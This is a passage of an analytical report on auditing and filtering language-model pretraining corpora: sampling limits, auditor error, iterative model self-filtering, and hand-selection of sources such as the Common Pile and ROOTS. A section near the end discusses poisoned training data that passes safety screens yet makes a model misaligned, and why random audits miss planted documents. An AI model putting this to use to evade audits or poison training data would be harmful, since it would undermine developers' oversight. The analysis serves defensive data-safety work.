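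The size of the corpus doesn't affect the limit on the share of harmful documents. A sample of 300,000 documents gives the same limit of 1 in 100,000 for a corpus 30 times as large, so auditing is far more practical than exhaustive review for a frontier developer. But in that larger corpus, the limit allows about 123,000 harmful documents. If a model can learn a dangerous technique from a fixed number of documents, the developer needs a limit on the number of harmful documents, not their share, and the required sample grows with the corpus.

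A clean sample is also hard to get. For a 90% chance of finding nothing harmful among 300,000 documents, the corpus could contain only about 140 harmful documents in total. If the sample contains one harmful document, the audit is still useful, but the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or from 4,100 harmful documents in the corpus to 6,500.

For most filters, a realistic audit would find some harmful documents and use them to estimate how many remain. If the blocklist's recall on web text is 98%, it leaves about 8,200 harmful documents among the 375 million it keeps. A random sample of 100,000 kept documents would contain about two of them. If recall is only 90%, the same sample would contain about 11. An audit of that size would usually distinguish the two cases. It would take 4.3 reviewer-years and cost $80,000 at the Sama price, plus fees for specialists to check difficult documents.

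### Sampling where harm is likely

Stratified sampling can make an estimate more precise for the same amount of reading. The developer divides the corpus into groups, called strata, by classifier score, source or subject. People read a random sample from each group, with extra reading where harmful text is likely. The developer then adds up the groups:

estimated harmful documents = sum of (documents in group × harmful share of its sample)

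Suppose 5% of the 375 million kept documents are near misses, such as pages with a single blocklisted term, and these include 90% of the 8,200 harmful documents that remain. The developer can afford to have people read 50,000 documents. If those were a simple random sample, the estimate of how many harmful documents remain would typically be off by about 7,800, making it almost useless.

The best split in this case is about 20,000 near misses and 30,000 other documents, which cuts the typical error to about 4,100. Simple random sampling would need nearly four times as much reading to match that. The developer would have to guess the split in advance, perhaps from a small pilot sample, and a bad guess would save less reading.

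Stratifying doesn't help in the same way with proving that harmful text is absent. If the 30,000 other documents sampled are all harmless, up to 1 in 10,000 documents in that group, or about 36,000, could still be harmful. A simple random sample of 50,000 with no harmful documents would have given a smaller upper limit, about 23,000 for the whole kept corpus. When reviewers concentrate on suspicious documents, they read fewer of the others, where a filter's unknown weaknesses are most likely to be.

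A developer might run two audits, a stratified one to help improve the filter and a simple random one to test whether the strata were well chosen. The random sample should stay out of the filter's training data, because a filter trained on the audit documents will look more accurate on them than it is on the rest of the corpus.

### Mistakes in the audit

Auditors also make mistakes, and false positives can ruin the estimate. The share of documents that they flag is:

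flagged share = recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

Suppose 1 document in 100,000 is harmful and the auditors have 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate. In a sample of 300,000, they would correctly flag about three documents and wrongly flag about 15,000. Anyone who took those flags at face value would conclude that about 5% of the corpus was harmful.

If the developer subtracts the expected false positives using a false positive rate of 4.9% when the real rate is 5%, the corrected estimate for the example corpus will be too high by about 450,000 documents. That is more than the number of harmful documents in the unfiltered corpus under the working assumptions.

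It is better to have specialists reread everything the auditors flag. Rereading 15,000 documents would take 960 hours and cost $96,000 at the specialist price. This is affordable, though it would add 40% to the audit's cost.

Misses have a smaller effect if they are random. With recall r, the limit becomes 3/(r × n). If auditors catch only 70% of harmful documents and find none in a sample of 300,000, up to about 5,900 harmful documents could remain instead of 4,100. The developer can estimate the auditors' recall by hiding known harmful documents in the sample.

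The correction fails for any kind of harm that auditors cannot recognise. Their recall for it is zero, so they would report no problem even if they read the whole corpus. Hidden test documents can reveal this only if whoever chose them knew about that kind of harm.

### Letting models clean their own corpus

Young (2025), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes repeating the filtering with a new model each time:

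1. The developer trains a model on the current corpus.
2. The model scores every document against written rules about acceptable content, called a constitution.
3. The developer removes the documents that score as too harmful.
4. The developer trains a new model on what is left, and repeats the process.

The process only removes documents, so the corpus must eventually stop changing. Young calls the result a self-consistent corpus, meaning that the final model rates every document in it as acceptable. This guarantee is weak because if the first model rated nothing as harmful, the process would stop at once and leave all the harmful text in place. Young acknowledges that self-consistency doesn't guarantee agreement with human values and that vague rules would produce a corpus with the same flaws.

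The more important argument concerns the rate of improvement. If every round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful documents, then after n rounds the share left is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 80%, the example corpus would go from 410,000 harmful documents to 82,000 after one round and 3,300 after three. The formula works only if each new classifier catches documents that the previous ones missed, because an unchanged classifier would give the same documents the same scores in the second round and remove nothing more.

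Models trained on similar data with the same rules may share blind spots. Suppose that none of them can recognise 5% of the harmful documents, and that each round removes 80% of the recognisable ones that remain:

| Rounds | Harmful documents left, no blind spot | Harmful documents left, 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82,000 | 98,400 |
| 2 | 16,400 | 36,100 |
| 3 | 3,300 | 23,600 |
| 5 | 130 | 20,600 |

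After the third round, almost all the text left in the last column is text that no model will ever remove. A developer that looked only at how many documents each round removed would think the corpus was nearly clean.

Filtering also removes harmless documents. If each round wrongly removed 1% of them, five rounds would remove about 20 million from the example corpus. Young offers a mathematical limit on the loss of useful text, based on how many documents are both useful and harmful. The limit does not account for harmless documents that a model removes by mistake, so a filter that deleted the entire corpus would exceed it.

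No experiment has tested Young's proposal. The nearest evidence comes from *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026), in which each model selected image and text data for the next. The models improved from round to round. But the experiment selected for quality, not safety, and each model chose from the full collection, so a later round could restore something that an earlier one had wrongly dropped. The paper also notes that training several models to get a better filter is expensive. A developer could avoid most of that cost by using each generation of its models to filter data for the next.

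A model trained on cleaner text might become worse at recognising harm. Young argues that harmful text would look unusual to such a model and so be easy to detect, at least when the harm is obvious. Rathi and Radford's results partly support this. Their filtered models' internal activity distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model's, but was less useful for telling neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model might therefore recognise virology as a subject but be unable to identify the few dangerous papers within it.

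Young's strongest argument is that people can audit the result. Models' internal workings are still hard to interpret, but anyone with the right knowledge can read a document. Repeated filtering would also produce a history of scores for each document. Auditors could concentrate on documents that one model accepted and the next rejected, or that stayed just below the threshold. These would be worth sampling separately, but auditors would still need a random sample to look for blind spots that all the models share.

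Using different models can reveal some blind spots, but people provide a more independent check if they don't see the models' scores. In O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline, Llama 3.3 70B extracted the blocklist terms, checked them and labelled the web documents. If Llama failed to identify a technique as important, the same error could affect all three steps. A virologist reading a sample of the documents the pipeline kept might notice the error, if the sample includes a document about that technique.

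### Harmful data that looks harmless

In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic found that training data can pass an automated safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Human readers might catch some of this data, especially if its creator had adapted it to deceive software rather than people. But they would have as much trouble as the screen if no single document was objectionable.

The harm may come from a combination of documents. Young gives the example of a chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a logistics tutorial that are acceptable separately but together help someone make something dangerous. Repeated filtering could leave a higher proportion of such risks, because it removes obviously harmful documents and keeps those that look harmless. The 3/n rule does not rule out such harm, since auditors could follow their instructions correctly, find 300,000 acceptable documents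 and still approve a corpus from which a model learns to misbehave.

Random sampling is also poor at finding deliberate tampering. If someone planted 500 documents in the example corpus, a random sample of 300,000 would have only about a 31% chance of including even one. The auditor who read it would then have to recognise it as part of an attack.

People might notice more if they read related documents together. An auditor who sees 200 stories from one source may notice that they all reward the same kind of deception, even if each story seems unremarkable. The developer could group documents by source, author or style and have people read a sample from each group. They would have to judge patterns, which ordinary keep-or-remove instructions don't cover, and many harmless collections also have a consistent point of view.

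The developer could also train small models on different parts of the corpus and compare how they behave. Chen and colleagues suggest influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributes to a particular ability or behaviour. People could then read the documents with the largest estimated influence and try to work out what they have in common. No one has shown that this works for filtering a whole corpus, and a small model may not react to the same documents as a large one. But it would direct reviewers to text that changes a model's behaviour, including text they would not have thought to flag.

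## Choosing sources by hand instead of documents

Reviewers would make far fewer decisions if they judged sources instead of documents, because each decision about a website, an archive or a dataset would cover thousands or millions of documents.

For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected openly licensed text for training language models. They used software to find web pages that mentioned an open licence, then manually checked the 1,000 websites with the most text. They approved 537 websites, which supplied about 6.9 million pages after cleaning, or nearly 13,000 each.

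### How text is spread across websites

The saving depends on how much of the text comes from the largest websites. In C4, a widely used English corpus made from Common Crawl, the largest is Google's patent archive. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) puts its share of the text at less than 0.05%, so the 100 largest websites together hold less than 5%.

The share of C4's text held by its 10,000 largest websites has to be estimated. If C4 has 15 million websites, the largest holds 0.05% of the text, and size falls by about a third with each doubling of rank, the largest 10,000 would hold about 5%.

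Text in other languages can be concentrated in far fewer websites. Common Crawl describes a project in which ten native Arabic speakers each judged 3,000 websites from samples of 20 articles. The 30,000 websites covered 78% of the articles in an Arabic corpus, so the largest 10,000 must hold at least 26% of the corpus's articles.

The table assumes 15 minutes per website. That seems realistic, because the Arabic project took about four months, or roughly 10 minutes per website if the annotators worked full time.

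| Largest websites reviewed | Reviewer-years | Cost at Sama price | English text covered (rough estimate) | Arabic articles covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.7 | $31,000 | 5% | At least 26% |
| 30,000 | 5 | $94,000 | 8% | At least 78% |
| 100,000 | 17 | $310,000 | 13% | At least 78% |

Even by the low English estimate, choosing websites would save a lot of work, since reading 5% of the example corpus would take about 875 reviewer-years. By the same estimate, the 100,000th website would have about 200 documents in a corpus of that size, so a 15-minute decision would still replace about 14 hours of reading. But 87% of the text would be on smaller websites, and the developer would have to discard it or leave it to software. *FineFineWeb*, which sorts web text by subject, used GPT-4 to label the top million web addresses.

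A quick look at a website can also miss harmful pages. If a tenth of its pages are harmful, a random sample of 20 will include none 12% of the time. If 1 page in 1,000 is harmful, the sample will miss them all 98% of the time. Some websites host huge numbers of unrelated writers, so a reviewer would have to judge each blog separately. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) lists three such websites, Blogspot, WordPress and Tumblr, among the largest in its corpus.

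### The case for deliberate collection

Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, argue that AI developers should learn from archivists. They contrast "laissez-faire" collection, which takes whatever the web offers, with "interventionist" collection, which selects material for a stated purpose. An archive starts with a mission statement about what to collect, and its staff then look for sources that fit. At the Hoover Archives in California, curators judge whether a source is authentic, rare and relevant. Staff then process the material and may discard individual documents, for example to protect someone's privacy. Archives keep records of these decisions.

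Their main example is WebText, the corpus OpenAI used to train GPT-2. It contained about 8 million documents that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. Reddit's American users were more likely to be young, male and urban, so the corpus reflected their interests. Jo and Gebru suggest that a developer who wants a model of American English should actively collect text from the people this method misses.

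Their concerns are mainly fairness, consent and privacy, but choosing sources by hand could also make a corpus safer. It excludes pages from unknown websites by default, whereas filtering a web crawl keeps any harmful page that reviewers or software fail to recognise.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, warns that developers who collect ever larger datasets build up "documentation debt". It recommends that they create datasets no larger than they can sufficiently document.

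How strict this rule is depends on what counts as documentation. A team can describe 30 sources in a few pages, but nobody can describe 410 million documents individually. Researchers can also document a large corpus after it is built, as *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) did for C4. It found a surprising amount of patent text and about 34 million tokens from US military websites. Such a description can help a developer decide where to look, but even a fully documented list of sources doesn't identify the dangerous pages within them.

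Jo and Gebru acknowledge that full-time curators and detailed records would be expensive for large datasets, and that selective collection gives curators a lot of power. They also warn that human supervision doesn't make a source "safe". News sites, for example, have editors but still have political biases.

### Whether chosen sources supply enough text

One objection is that capable models need more text than people can choose. *Organize the Web* (2025) notes that developers often add selected websites such as Wikipedia to their corpora, but that these are small compared with Common Crawl.

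The Common Pile is a good test of this objection. It has 30 sources, including scientific papers, patents, court decisions, old books and computer code. Kandpal and colleagues also picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed their videos. After cleaning, the collection held about 460 billion tokens, slightly less than the example corpus. To train a model on 1 trillion tokens, the researchers repeated most of the sources six times.

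They compared this model, Comma, with models of about the same size trained on unlicensed text. The table shows scores on exam questions (MMLU), common-sense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and programming (HumanEval), and the average for all eleven tests:

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
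| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

Comma did slightly better than Llama 1 overall, but it would have been a point behind without the two programming tests. Its weakness in common sense may come from the choice of sources, which included few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports. A version trained on 2 trillion tokens was also competitive with similar models, but some sources appeared up to 16 times in its training data, and Kandpal and colleagues think this repetition held it back.

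Hand-chosen sources can therefore supply enough text for a small model of the kind developers released in 2023. The comparison with Qwen3 suggests they are not enough for a leading model, though Qwen3 also had 36 times as much training. The Common Pile's sources had to be openly licensed, so a developer choosing only for safety could use far more text, including recent books and newspapers.

Such sources are getting harder to access, however. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) audited 14,000 websites and found that new restrictions between 2023 and 2024 had put at least 5% of C4's tokens completely off limits to crawlers. The share was at least 28% among the most actively maintained and important sources, which a careful curator would be most likely to want.

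### How volunteers built ROOTS

The largest precedent is ROOTS, the corpus behind the language model BLOOM. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how BigScience, a year-long collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers from 60 countries, built it. The corpus has 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Participants chose and documented the sources for 62% of it.

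BigScience held events with local groups, such as the African research network Masakhane, where people proposed and described sources in their own languages. The events produced a catalogue of 252 sources. Participants also suggested websites, for a total of 614 including the home pages of catalogued sources. Many were unusable because they were missing from Common Crawl, had no ordinary web pages, or had too little text left after cleaning. The websites yielded 147 datasets.

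The other 38% of ROOTS came from OSCAR, a ready-made web crawl. BigScience added it because the hand-chosen sources provided about a third less text than the project needed to make the best use of its computing power, and because it wanted its model to be comparable with earlier ones trained on web crawls.

BigScience used OSCAR only for the 13 languages in which native speakers could help set the filters' thresholds. A tool showed them which documents a filter would remove, and they set thresholds for features such as repeated words, special characters and words common in pornographic spam. The filters removed 5% of documents in Basque, 17% in English and 49% in Bengali. The speakers were therefore adjusting rules for millions of pages without reading most of them.

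Even after filtering, the English web crawl tended to have more flagged words than the chosen sources. This is modest evidence that source selection helps limit sexual content, though a flagged word doesn't make a page harmful.

Laurençon and colleagues list several remaining problems. Their software removed only some personal information, and they could not ask the people who wrote the crawled pages for consent. Relying on large digital sources also favoured privileged groups and their ways of speaking. Despite the effort to include African languages, the corpus had only 0.4 gigabytes of text from the African language area, compared with 1,322 from Eurasia.

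### An audit of web text in many languages

A small team can find very bad sources quickly. For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers checked up to 100 random lines from each of 205 collections of text in five public datasets. Each collection covered one language or language pair. In 87 collections, less than half of the sampled text was usable, and in 15 none of it was. Much of the text labelled as Hawaiian in one dataset was Twi, a language spoken in Ghana.

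Reviewing 100 lines took less than two minutes when they were well-formed English, but up to two hours when a volunteer didn't know the language and had to use dictionaries and web searches. On one dataset of translations, non-speakers agreed with proficient speakers on 79% of simple judgements about whether a line was correct. That is good enough to identify a useless collection, but judging whether a text is hateful or dangerous requires a much better understanding of the language.

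The audit also offers some support for choosing websites. ParaCrawl, a set of translations from selected websites, averaged 76% correct lines per language, compared with 29% for CCAligned, which drew on Common Crawl as a whole. In 11 of CCAligned's languages, more than 10% of the sampled lines were pornographic. The comparison favors ParaCrawl, though, because it covered fewer languages, most of them European. Kreutzer and colleagues credit website selection only with keeping out text in the wrong language.

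For some languages, people could read all the pretraining data. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the multilingual version of C4 has 2.7 trillion tokens of English but only 600,000 of Javanese. At the same reading speed as for English, one person could read all the Javanese in about 32 hours.

### Toxic websites and dangerous science

Source review works best when most of a website's pages are alike. A reviewer can recognise a forum devoted to racial hatred, or a shop selling stolen data, from a few pages, and so sees much less disturbing text than someone reading the whole site. A developer can still include some toxic sites. In the 4chan experiments described earlier, the researchers could add a measured amount of toxic text because they knew its source. For websites that may contain child sexual abuse material, a developer should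 rely on lists from organisations with legal authority to investigate.

Much dangerous scientific knowledge, however, comes from reputable sources. The 24,453 proxy papers in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues came from PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research. A reviewer judging sources would approve PubMed at once. The Common Pile includes 3.8 million papers from PubMed's full-text archive. Even if these included all the proxy papers, rejecting the archive would discard about 156 other papers for each proxy paper.

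Choosing sources for quality can even increase a model's exposure to dangerous science. Scientific papers made up more than a third of Comma's training text. The largest collection of them appeared six times, and its most common subjects were medicine and biology. Kandpal and colleagues ran automated toxicity filters on many of their sources but not on these papers, and such filters would be unlikely to catch a calmly written laboratory method anyway.

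Excluding the whole field would remove a lot of ordinary health information along with any dangerous papers. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) measured the effect of leaving out websites that don't allow crawling. Just nine medical websites, including BioMed Central and WebMD, accounted for about 10 billion tokens.

A developer could instead divide the archive into smaller sources, such as journals, and have specialists read papers only from the riskiest ones. Reading all 3.8 million papers would take about 1,300 reviewer-years, or $190 million at $100 an hour for specialists. If the riskiest journals held 2% of the text, reading them would take 26 reviewer-years and cost about $3.9 million. The specialists would still miss a dangerous method published in a journal nobody had thought to include.
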